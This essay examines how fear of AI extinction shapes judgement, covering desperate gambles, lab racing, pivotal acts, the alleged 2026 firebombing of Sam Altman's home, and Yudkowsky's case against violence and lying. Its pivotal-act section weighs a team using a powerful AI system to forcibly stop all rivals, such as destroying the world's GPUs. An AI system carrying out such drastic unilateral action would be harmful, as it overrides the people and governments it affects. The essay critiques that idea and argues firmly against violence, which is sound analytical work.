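In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined a reader who admits that their clever scheme will almost certainly fail, but argues that everyone dies anyway if it does, so they may as well act as if it will work. His practical objection is that people do this repeatedly. When they meet another unpleasant fact that they think would doom them, they assume it away too. If a plan relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so the planner is almost certainly making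 decisions for a world that isn't the real one.

He also thought that plans in this field do much worse than they look. He would give a plan that seemed certain to work, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance, and he thought a plan that seemed to have a 40% chance really had none. That can't be literally true of every plan, and he gave no data for it. But engineers know that new and complicated projects go wrong in ways their designers didn't foresee, and someone who badly needs a plan to work is poorly placed to look for its faults.

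Ladish replied that any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to go right. Working on one of them is legitimate even for someone who doubts the others will happen. For example, a treaty on superintelligence needs a reliable way to check whether countries are secretly training banned systems, and an engineer can develop one even if she thinks governments probably won't sign.

The engineer and the planner with the scheme face the same poor odds, but the engineer works to improve them. If success takes five steps with a 30% chance each, and her work raises one of them to 60%, the total chance doubles from 0.24% to 0.49%, which saves about 19 million lives in expectation. Assuming that a step will succeed doesn't make it more likely to, and may do harm. Suppose a company reasons that if alignment is hard everyone will die anyway, so it should assume alignment is easy and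 skip most of its safety tests. If alignment is actually moderately hard, those tests might have saved everyone.

A person working on a step that is unlikely to succeed should still write down how unlikely it is and ask what would be lost if the other steps failed. The engineer would lose a few years, but the company would lose its chance of a good outcome in the cases where caution would have been enough.

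### What desperation does to judgement

People often gamble for reasons other than the average payoff. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, yet 92% chose it. When the choice was between gaining 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, 80% of people took the certain gain, although the gamble was now better on average. The money was imaginary, but people in many later experiments have also taken more risks to avoid losses than to make gains.

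People can see the same outcome as a gain or a loss depending on how it is described. In 1981 the same psychologists asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the options as saving 200 people for certain or having a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain rescue. When they described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble.

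Accepting doom could make people either more or less willing to gamble. Someone who still counts on a long future will see every bad forecast as a loss and may take wild risks to win that future back. Someone who has come to terms with probable doom may see each extra chance of survival as a gain and be less tempted. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people who haven't made peace with their losses will accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. If so, it is sensible to grieve first and plan afterwards, though their experiments involved money, not survival.

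A different theory explains why some desperate people are right to gamble. Biologists who study foraging describe a small bird in winter that must eat enough by dusk to survive the night. The bird should avoid risks if its usual feeding ground will provide barely enough food, but try somewhere unpredictable if it won't, because the bird will die whether it falls slightly short or finds nothing.

Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle applied this idea to human poverty. In their desperation threshold model, people try above all to keep meeting their basic needs, so those just above the threshold should be unusually cautious and those below it unusually willing to take risks, including crime. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* builds on the model and counts respect as a basic need alongside food. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, volunteers played a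 short game in which falling below a threshold led them to steal, which reduced trust and destroyed cooperation. The players were fairly well off and playing for small cash bonuses, so the game is weak evidence about real poverty. But preventing AI doom depends on agreements between rivals, which would be harder to reach if desperate behaviour destroyed trust.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, surveyed 472 adults in France and the UK monthly. Participants chose repeatedly between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum that rose from €100 to €700. Anyone who took the gamble more than four times out of seven turned down a certain sum larger than the gamble's average payoff of €400.

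| Group of survey answers | Took more than four gambles | Took none |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to unavoidable costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by people's own sense of security | 12% | 23.7% |

People who felt least secure were twice as likely as average to gamble recklessly, but among them, those who refused every gamble still outnumbered the reckless two to one. The model predicts a V-shaped pattern, in which risk-taking falls and then rises again as resources shrink. This pattern appeared clearly in only one of the statistical tests, and only when the researchers measured resources by people's own sense of security. They point out that an unmeasured source of panic could make people both feel poor and say they would gamble.

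Extending these results from money to p(doom) would be a guess. If they carry over, most people who feel doomed will become more cautious and a small minority much more reckless. The average reaction would be a poor guide to the danger, because one person acting alone can do a great deal of harm. A person who notices that they are increasingly drawn to drastic plans has reason to sleep on the decision and ask somebody calmer.

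### "We must build it first"

Some AI developers use the reasoning behind desperate gambles to justify their own work. Their argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever we do.
2. A careful laboratory is more likely to build it safely than a careless one.
3. So a careful laboratory should try to get there first.

Anthropic has long defended its work on the strongest systems with roughly this argument. A laboratory at the frontier can also study dangerous behaviour in the newest systems, show competitors that precautions are affordable, and speak to governments with more authority than an outside critic.

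The argument for joining the race starts with a prediction about rivals, but joining makes that prediction less reliable because a new competitor affects how fast the others go. To use invented figures, suppose that if a careful laboratory stays out, a careless rival builds superintelligence with a 20% chance that humanity survives. If the careful laboratory joins, it wins half the time, and humanity then has a 50% chance of survival. Joining raises the overall chance to 35%. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, the chance might fall to 30% when the careful laboratory wins and 10% when the rival does, which brings the overall chance back to 20%. The dispute depends largely on how much a careful competitor speeds up the rest.

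The unilateralist's curse makes such gambles even harder to justify. If five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a deadly system safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. Adding a sixth laboratory that is twice as careful, with a 5% chance of the same mistake, raises this to 44%. The sixth laboratory reduces the risk only if it makes the other five more careful or gets far enough ahead to stop them.

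Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical parallel in Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, which continued without him.

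Rotblat's original decision may have been reasonable given what he knew, and historians would tell the story differently if Germany had been close to a bomb. But his case shows how fear of rivals can start a project that continues after the fear has gone. A laboratory can reduce this danger by announcing in advance what would make it stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Such a promise is useful only if someone outside the company can judge when it applies, because each laboratory tends to think of itself as the careful one.

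### Pivotal acts

The "build it first" argument leaves open what the winner should do next. Even if a careful laboratory builds a safe superintelligence, humanity may still die if a careless one builds a dangerous system six months later. Yudkowsky therefore argued that the first team would need to carry out a pivotal act, a single step drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a deadly system. In June 2022 he used the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, to show roughly how much power this would take, though he said he wouldn't actually do that.

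Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, had criticised plans of this kind in April 2022. He argued that intending to carry one out does harm long before anyone can act on it. Governments and rival companies that suspect a laboratory of planning to shut them down by force have a reason to distrust it and race against it. Inside the laboratory, people find it harder to trust colleagues who are comfortable forcing their will on the world. Critch agreed that the world might need a dramatic change to become safe, but he argued that several institutions could bring it about together, so one team did not have to impose it. For instance, researchers could use AI to demonstrate the danger, and governments could then restrict AI.

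Yudkowsky's side has a serious argument against waiting for governments to agree. Governments are slow, many don't understand the danger, and no international process will finish in time if a careless rival is only a few months behind. A team that could prevent extinction might be making a catastrophic mistake by waiting for approval.

By the formula above, the act can also be worth doing. Suppose a team is right that its system has a 90% chance of doing exactly what the team intends, that success would make humanity safe, and that failure would kill everyone. The act is then worth doing if humanity's chance of survival would otherwise be below 90%. Someone who puts that chance at 60% should therefore want the team to go ahead.

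The weak point is the 90% estimate. It would come from a few exhausted people who have spent years racing to reach this moment. They would be judging a kind of system that nobody has used before, and they couldn't test the act on a small scale. If the right figure were 50%, acting would lower humanity's chance of survival from 60% to 50%. Several teams might also reach this position at about the same time, and the most confident would act first.

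Yudkowsky's and Critch's supporters therefore disagree mainly about whether governments could act fast enough and whether a team could know that its system was safe. Outsiders might help settle the second question by examining the system before anyone used it. A laboratory that keeps its plan secret gives up this check, its best protection against its own optimism, but letting outsiders in is already a move towards Critch's approach.

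If an international agreement with inspections and penalties were ready before any company got close to building a powerful AI system, the first team to build one would not have to choose between acting alone and waiting for others to destroy the world. This would remove the best reason for a pivotal act. Little is lost if the effort to prepare an agreement fails, and the effort is useful whether p(doom) is 10% or 90%.

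## Violence in the name of preventing extinction

A laboratory planning a pivotal act can at least claim that it would stop everyone else from building a deadly system, but someone who attacks an AI executive can't, because the companies would carry on without the executive. The best-known people who warn of AI doom reject violence, and there are few known cases. But in April 2026 prosecutors accused a young man of trying to kill the head of OpenAI, and he had written about human extinction.

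### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It briefly set a security gate on fire and injured nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. They say he arrived there less than an hour after the attack and threatened to burn the building down.

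Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to kill the chief executive, carrying a document entitled "Your Last Warning" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). In it, they say, he admitted the attempt, called for the killing of other AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked readers to join him. He allegedly emailed a version to his former college the same day. The complaint also quotes him on "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

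No court has ruled on these accusations. California has charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson, and attempted criminal threats. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), and faces between 19 years and life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10.

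The FBI agent in charge called the attack planned and targeted. The suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" and blamed an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the defence also says he is autistic. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently become ill, and that they had been trying to get him treatment.

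ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard on 8 July that the accused man has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion. Diversion lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, but Ward said the defence was not seeking it at that time. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now being treated. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

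Planning and psychosis can occur together. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had checked into a San Francisco hotel four days before the attack. Police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him, in case she had helped. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Nobody has shown a link between the attack and a shooting two days later, when Moreno-Gama was already in custody.

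Stop AI is a small group known for blocking the entrances to AI companies' offices. A few months earlier, in November 2025, it announced that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money. It said he had also renounced nonviolence and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. The group expelled him and warned the police, and *Wired* reported that OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside.

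Three days after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, in which he wrote that all the leaders of his movement were begging their supporters not to be violent. One commenter had heard that Stop AI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide pause in AI development, had both rejected Moreno-Gama's open interest in violence. This secondhand claim conflicts with Ward's account that her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures.

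### Why Yudkowsky thinks violence cannot work

Yudkowsky's argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to cover the whole world.
2. No executive, researcher or company is essential to AI. If one drops out, others carry on.
3. Stopping a small part of the research therefore delays doom slightly and saves nobody permanently.
4. Violence turns the public and politicians against the cause, and a worldwide ban needs their support.
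5. So violence can't prevent extinction, and it makes the law that could prevent it less likely.

He means this to hold however high a person's p(doom) is. If your child may have terminal cancer, he writes, it doesn't matter whether you are 10% or 99.9% sure, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One commenter thought this would not persuade people tempted by violence, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI. They suggested the example of a parent who attacks smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from coming back, because smoking does cause cancer but the attacks would still not help her.

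Under the formula for desperate gambles, no p(doom) can justify an attack that has no chance of securing humanity's survival and some chance of doing harm. But if humanity's chance of survival is 1% and a failed attack would cut it to 0.9%, someone who ignored every other objection would need only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success to favour the attack. So Yudkowsky has to show that the chance is far smaller than that, which he attempts to do with his first three premises.

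If a superintelligence really could kill everyone, a ban must be worldwide. Yudkowsky writes that data centres in Iceland would be as dangerous as any others if they were the only legal ones. A commenter replied that local and national efforts still help, because they buy time and make it easier for other countries to follow. Yudkowsky's own experience supports this. He told the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a foreign one could kill people just as easily, and they later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. A national law can lead to an international one in this way, but a firebombing gives other countries no law to copy.

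Yudkowsky's own proposal also relies on force. Countries would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision and, as a last resort, destroy an illegal data centre with a conventional airstrike. Some critics see little difference between this and terrorism. He answers that lawful force comes from a few known sources under published rules, so people can predict and avoid it. A reader in Russia pointed out that this describes a well-run state, and that some Russian laws seem designed so that everyone breaks them.

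Lawful force can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky would threaten even North Korea with a strike on an illegal data centre, and he doesn't think North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 5% would have to weigh the risk of a war that could kill millions against the danger from that one data centre. It would at least have advisers, allies and some obligation to justify its decision.

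The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 was a rough test of the claim that nobody is essential. Within days Microsoft had offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. The board gave way and reinstated him in under a week. If he had not returned, much of the same work would probably have continued at another company.

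Attackers killed four scientists connected to Iran's nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012 and a fifth, its most senior figure, in 2020. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than it had ever gone. The killings may have slowed the programme, though nobody knows how fast it would have moved without them. But they didn't stop a programme confined to one country, and the AI industry has far more experts and money to replace its losses.

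Some individuals do matter more than others. A cautious executive's successor might be reckless, or a reckless one's successor cautious, but an attacker can't choose the successor. The premise that people are replaceable is also uncomfortable for those who quit AI companies in protest. Yudkowsky concedes that researchers are right that others would take their place. This is the "someone else will build it" argument again, and only an agreement that binds all the companies answers it.

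The claim about delay is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not reduce the deaths by 5%, because everyone would still die slightly later, and would not add 5% to the time left, because many researchers work in parallel. But a commenter argued that if Google's AI laboratory closed, humanity might gain months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. Delay is valuable, as the earlier calculation for one extra year showed.

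An attack is a very bad way to delay AI. Companies would probably tighten security, tell the public less and win sympathy. Suppose an attack delayed AI by a day but made governments one percentage point less likely to agree to a ten-year halt. It would gain a day and lose more than a month of expected delay.

### Does violence cost a movement support?

Yudkowsky says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in states with a functioning police force. The best-known such statistics come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted 53% of the nonviolent campaigns as successes, against 26% of the violent ones. They explained the gap mainly by participation. Far more people, including the old and the cautious, will join a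 march than a guerrilla army, and soldiers are more reluctant to fire on marchers.

Critics of the data argue that people may take up arms precisely where peaceful protest has no hope, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Historians may also overlook small peaceful campaigns that failed early, and some campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots and other unarmed violence were associated with moves towards democracy in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that success had become rarer for both violent and nonviolent campaigns, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010.

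These criticisms make the 53% and 26% figures weaker evidence about the effect of violence itself. They matter less for AI, because nobody who fears extinction is leading a mass uprising against a dictatorship. Max Abrahms (2006) studied a case closer to AI, 28 groups that the US government had listed as terrorist organisations, and found that they achieved their policy goals about 7% of the time. Most of those goals were very ambitious, so the groups might have failed without violence too, but a worldwide halt to superintelligence is also very ambitious.

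The best evidence on how violence affects public opinion in a democracy comes from American protests in the 1960s. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent Black-led protests moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed such studies and thought it 90% likely that peaceful protests work, 80% likely that violent ones don't, and only 40% likely that violence backfires. Another reader objected that researchers may be reluctant to publish findings that violence works, and that successful movements tend to play down their violent members afterwards.

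The same reader cited the Weathermen, American radicals who carried out bombings in the 1970s, some of whom later held comfortable university posts. But the group failed in its goal of overthrowing the American government.

A more serious difficulty is that extremists can make moderates look reasonable. In online experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), people who read about a movement with a radical wing supported its moderate wing more, and radical tactics caused the effect. The radical wing itself gained no support. But the participants read descriptions that clearly separated the two groups. In politics, opponents have a reason to blur them, and Yudkowsky complains that some do.

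The studies don't prove that violence always reduces support for a movement, and Yudkowsky is more confident about this than the evidence justifies. But none of them suggests that a lone attack on an executive would bring governments closer to a treaty. A movement that wants a law needs legislators' support, and few legislators want to be seen giving in to a firebombing.

Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky argued mainly from effectiveness, as if terrorism would be acceptable if it worked. He has denied that it would be, and pointed to an earlier essay on why people should not trust themselves to decide that the end justifies the means. Arguing from effectiveness makes sense for readers who have already talked themselves out of ordinary morality. But a reader who finds a flaw in that argument still has no right to kill anybody. A firebomb at a family home also endangers guards and neighbours.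 Altman responded to the attack by publishing a photograph of his husband and young son.

### If the law does not act

One commenter asked, "And when the Law refuses to act?" They noted that technology companies have immense resources for lobbying, and asked whether any moral principle made violence by private citizens always wrong. One person replied that, in Yudkowsky's view, humanity would then go extinct, hopefully with some dignity. Another reply was that the American and Chinese militaries would protect their countries' AI industries, and that defeating both would be much harder than passing a law.

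The second reply is better. Government refusal to act doesn't make violence effective, because companies can still replace whoever they lose and a superintelligence built anywhere is still dangerous everywhere. Yudkowsky's title is slightly stronger than his argument, though, since he hasn't shown that law is the only thing that could help. Engineers might solve alignment, or a frightening accident might lead companies to stop, and neither involves attacking anyone.

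Another commenter appealed to self-defence, arguing that people with no legal recourse can't be expected to do nothing about those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Ordinary ideas of self-defence allow force only when a threat is imminent, nothing milder would do, and the force might stop it. Shooting an attacker usually ends the attack, but killing an executive leaves the data centres running. The danger is also a disputed forecast, and the few who act on it alone are likely to be the most mistaken, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

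A refusal by governments may not last, either. Yudkowsky compares AI with nuclear weapons. People after 1945 feared that every country would build them, and they responded with treaties and inspections, not attacks on the owners of uranium mines. In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The comparison has limits, because the main treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the war, which is too long a wait for someone who expects doom within ten.

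Governments can move faster after a scare. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. A commenter concluded that states restrict a dangerous technology only once its harm is obvious, and advised campaigners to draft legislation in advance. That plan would fail if the first obvious harm killed everybody. But it gives people who despair of today's politicians something useful to do, and they can also vote, strike, sue, resign or take part in peaceful civil disobedience.

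### Do warnings of extinction cause violence?

Some critics blame people like Yudkowsky even for attacks those people condemn. They argue that if a speaker tells millions of people that a few companies are about to kill their children, a listener will eventually act on it. Yudkowsky calls this the charge of "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence likely somewhere, though no one can predict who will commit it.

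The charge could be true even if warnings drive very few people to violence. If they reached 100 million people and moved one in 50 million to violence, two attacks would follow. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate. The phrase "impending extinction" in the accused man's alleged writings suggests that he picked up the idea somewhere. In the American survey of apocalyptic beliefs, people who expected humans to cause the end of the world also tended to support more extreme action, though not necessarily violence.

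There are other possible causes. His lawyer says that he was psychotic, and a person in that state might have fixed on a different enemy if he had never heard of AI doom. Hostility to AI companies also has many sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that polls show most Americans are pessimistic about AI, generally because of nearer worries such as jobs and human relationships. Altman suggested that a critical profile in the *New Yorker* that week might have played a part, and added that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. A single case can't show how much each of these influences mattered, or that warnings about AI doom had no influence.

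Yudkowsky mainly replies that a claim doesn't become false because somebody might use it to argue for violence. This is correct, but it answers only the critics who treat the attack as evidence against AI doom. Others could accept that the danger may be real and still object to how people describe it. "Many experts think this could kill everyone, and here is the treaty we want" and "these men are murdering your family" rest on the same forecast, but the second is much more likely to lead a disturbed listener to see a particular man as a target.

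He also argues that staying silent would do more harm than the attacks. Even a tiny cut in the probability of doom would save more lives in expectation than a handful of attacks could take, though nobody can measure such a cut, and someone who puts that probability near zero will see only the harm from the attacks. But even that person has reason not to let the threat of violence decide what others may discuss. Movements against war, abortion and pollution have all had violent supporters, and a rule that silenced every such movement would let any attacker shut down any debate.

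Some opponents of regulation may add to the danger. Yudkowsky quotes posts in which accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, taunt people who fear extinction for not being violent. He tells young readers that nobody would taunt them this way unless violence helped the taunter's side. This overestimates how much the taunters plan, since many people post provocations for attention. One of the posts he quoted was a joke meant to make his own point, as a commenter told him. Still, "if you really believed it, you would attack them" is a dangerous thing to tell an unstable person. It is also bad reasoning, because believing in a danger is no reason to do something that wouldn't reduce it.

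If warnings carry some risk of violence, offering people peaceful ways to act may reduce it. A person who believes that extinction is near and that no lawful action can help has fewer reasons to stay within the law. A warning that comes with a petition, a meeting or a bill to support weakens the belief that lawful action is useless. Nobody has tested whether this prevents violence over AI, and it would probably do little for someone having a psychotic episode.

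Organised groups can also notice when a member is in trouble. The members of Stop AI who raised the alarm in 2025 knew their co-founder well enough to see that he had changed, which no one could have seen from an online post. Expelling a person protects the group's reputation, but it also leaves him alone with his beliefs, away from the people most likely to notice a threat. A group that expels someone for talking about violence should tell his family, or the police if the threat is serious, and try to get him to a doctor.

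## Does a standard of dignity prevent unethical shortcuts?

A group can expel or report a dangerous member, but usually only after that person has begun to justify what they plan to do. Yudkowsky's 2022 post suggests a way to stop people earlier. He thought someone who aims to help humanity die with dignity would refuse an unethical shortcut, meaning a lie, crime or act of violence that people defend as necessary to prevent AI doom. He gave himself as the example, calling himself a "relatively safe" person to be near while the world was ending.

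He set out his reasons in a dialogue with an imaginary questioner, who keeps suggesting things like lying to keep everyone calm. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. People who expect doom will think of lies and crimes that seem likely to prevent it.
2. Such schemes almost never work, because the people who invent them overlook most of the consequences.
3. Nobody should give up their ethics for a scheme that won't save the world.
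4. Lying is especially harmful, because people will need to trust each other if a real chance of survival appears.
5. Many people are bad at seeing indirect consequences, so they shouldn't choose actions by calculating consequences.
6. Asking "is this dignified?" gives the same answer as a good calculation, and gives it faster.

Yudkowsky uses "dignity" in two senses. In his technical sense, dignity is measured by humanity's log odds of survival, so any act that raises the odds is dignified, even a theft. This sense rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut would fail to raise the odds. He also uses the word in its ordinary sense, to mean telling the truth, staying composed and facing facts. The argument that dignity prevents unethical shortcuts works only if both senses rule out lies and crimes, which depends mostly on whether such schemes fail.

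### Do the schemes really fail?

Yudkowsky gives general reasons for thinking so but no data. He points to the difficulty of the problem and to the kind of person who comes up with these schemes. Someone who answers every objection with "if that's true, we're all doomed anyway" never fixes the faults other people find. Such schemes also use up money and talent that sounder projects could have had.

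But unethical acts sometimes achieve their aim, and Yudkowsky discussed one in his October 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*. In 1944 the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and his helpers sank a civilian ferry carrying heavy water that German scientists wanted for their atomic research, killing eighteen people. The ferry's watchman had caught them on board but let them go because he believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Yudkowsky thought that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he could not say a word against what Haukelid did.

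The ferry attack had features that unethical shortcuts to stop AI lack. The saboteurs knew which boat to sink, Germany could not easily replace its cargo, and their commanders in London had approved the attack. The AI industry has many companies and no comparable single target. The ferry case shows that a terrible act can work, but it gives little reason to think one would work against AI.

In the post, Yudkowsky also holds shortcuts to a stricter standard than honest work. He counts an honest project as worthwhile if it adds a small fraction of a bit to humanity's log odds of survival, yet he rejects a shortcut because it won't save the world. Hardly anything a single person does will save the world. A lie that raised $100,000 for good research might improve the odds as much as an honest grant of the same size. To rule out such lies, he has to show that they do more harm than good on average,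 not just that they won't prevent doom.

*Ethical Injunctions* contains a better argument for this. Yudkowsky describes some acts as black-swan bets, which usually bring a small gain and occasionally bring a disaster the person never thought of. Someone who gets away with a few lies takes this as evidence that lying works. But if each lie has a 2% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one of 35 lies comes out is about 50%. If the harm from exposure outweighs all the small gains put together, the liar has been losing on average from the start, even during the years when lying seemed to work.

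### When survival looks more likely

Yudkowsky wrote that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", but he allowed that there might be an argument about breaking them if the world were actually going to be saved. Someone who reasons this way becomes more tempted to break their ethics as the outlook improves.

Suppose a lie would double humanity's odds of survival, which adds one bit to the log odds. If the chance of survival is 1%, the lie raises it to about 2%, so it has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone. If the chance is 50%, the lie raises it to about 67%, so it has about a one-in-six chance of saving everyone. A person who would lie only for at least a one-in-ten chance of saving everyone would lie in the second case but not the first.

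This is awkward for a standard that Yudkowsky hopes will help people survive. If a treaty began to look possible, campaigners who had refused to lie because they thought all was lost would have a reason to reconsider, just when governments most needed to believe them. Hope can also rise for good reasons. In his 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky described "a tiny flash of hope" on hearing that people outside the industry thought the obvious answer was not to build AGI.

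The best reply is that when survival is more likely, a lie can do more harm as well as more good. A lie that halves the odds of survival lowers a 1% chance to 0.5%, but a 50% chance to 33%. If lies do more harm than good when humanity's chances are poor, they do much more harm when its chances are even. So a person who refuses to lie because the lie would backfire has more reason to refuse as hope rises, and only a person who refuses because success is out of reach has less.

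The earlier calculation about desperate gambles seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it made risky plans easier to justify when survival was unlikely. But it gave each plan a fixed chance of working, however bad the situation was, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that whatever makes survival unlikely also makes clever schemes unlikely to work. That is plausible if p(doom) is high because alignment is very hard, since fraud doesn't make the engineering easier. It is less convincing to someone whose p(doom) is high because companies and governments won't listen. They may believe that only lawful methods are hopeless, in which case their pessimism won't discourage them from breaking the law.

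### What lies cost other people

Yudkowsky argued that if good people were liars, their words would stop carrying information and they couldn't coordinate with anyone. This would happen even if some lies were never discovered, as long as listeners suspected that people who fear doom would lie about it.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then a scientist warns her about it. If scientists give such a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to 67%. Now suppose that half of scientists would warn her 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because they think any scare helps the cause. The same warning should then raise her estimate only to 17%, even if it comes from an honest scientist, because she can't tell which kind of scientist is warning her.

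Everyone who warns about AI therefore shares the harm from a lie, while the liar's own project gets the money or attention, which makes lying tempting. Yudkowsky added that deceptions are hard to undo. If researchers have spent years telling the public that everything is fine, people have little reason to believe them when something can finally be done.

The premise is the strongest in the argument, but it doesn't show that every lie is wrong. Lying to a criminal who is looking for his victim does very little damage to public trust, and few people would hold it against the liar. Politicians and advertisers also mislead people constantly, yet societies still sign treaties. Honesty is unusually important for AI doom because nobody can yet observe the disaster, so almost all the evidence most people have is what experts tell them.

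The post ends by joking that all of it was an April Fool's prank, which fits poorly with this. Yudkowsky meant to give frightened readers an easy way out of believing it. But in December 2025 Kraus still introduced the post as "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke". A researcher who wants outsiders to take a warning literally is better off not giving them a reason to doubt it.

### Who should calculate?

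Yudkowsky uses the example of robbing a bank to help the poor to show who shouldn't reason from consequences. When asked what would follow from the robbery, some people think of the cost of insurance, the chance of getting caught, the damage to their cause's reputation, and what would happen if everybody did the same. Others count only the poor people who got the money. They may feel that the robbery is wrong, but they treat that feeling as an objection to thinking about consequences, not as a sign that they have missed one. He advises them to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

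The advice is sensible, but the people who most need it are the least likely to take it, because people who overlook indirect consequences don't notice the omission. Someone who has concluded that fraud would save the world will naturally think he is good at calculating consequences. When the imaginary questioner says that the bank example obviously isn't aimed at him, Yudkowsky replies that the questioner has just proposed the same thing with different details.

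Yudkowsky's 2008 essays are more cautious, because he doesn't exempt anyone, including himself. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, published six days before *Ethical Injunctions*, he argued that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, even though the result benefits them. He called this running on "corrupted hardware". A person can't fix the problem by recalculating to allow for it, because they would be using the same brain.

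By 2022 he thought he could recognise a bad argument for abandoning ethics the way a film audience recognises a villain's speech, but he admitted that some of his admirers couldn't. He said he had failed to teach them what he knew, and that in hindsight he would have warned them not to try. He also told readers not to take any of this as a promise to be nice. He mostly expected to behave well because he expected no other option to be worth choosing.

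Someone could fairly object that a safeguard is of limited use if the person who proposed it couldn't pass it on to his own followers. Yudkowsky would reply that a reader who can't follow the reasoning about consequences can still ask whether an act is dignified. But that depends on the reader having the right idea of dignity. One commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* said that the word should mean doing sane things and caring about survival, rather than not making a fuss or not looking strange. A person who understood it in the second way would avoid embarrassing protests but see nothing undignified in a discreet fraud.

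### Resignation and martyrdom

Some people hear "die with dignity" as advice to give up, as Ladish did when it made him think of assisted dying. Hearing it that way makes people less likely to commit a crime for the cause, but only because it makes them less likely to do anything for it. Yudkowsky conceded something similar when he wrote that someone with no idea what was coming would be even safer to be around than he was.

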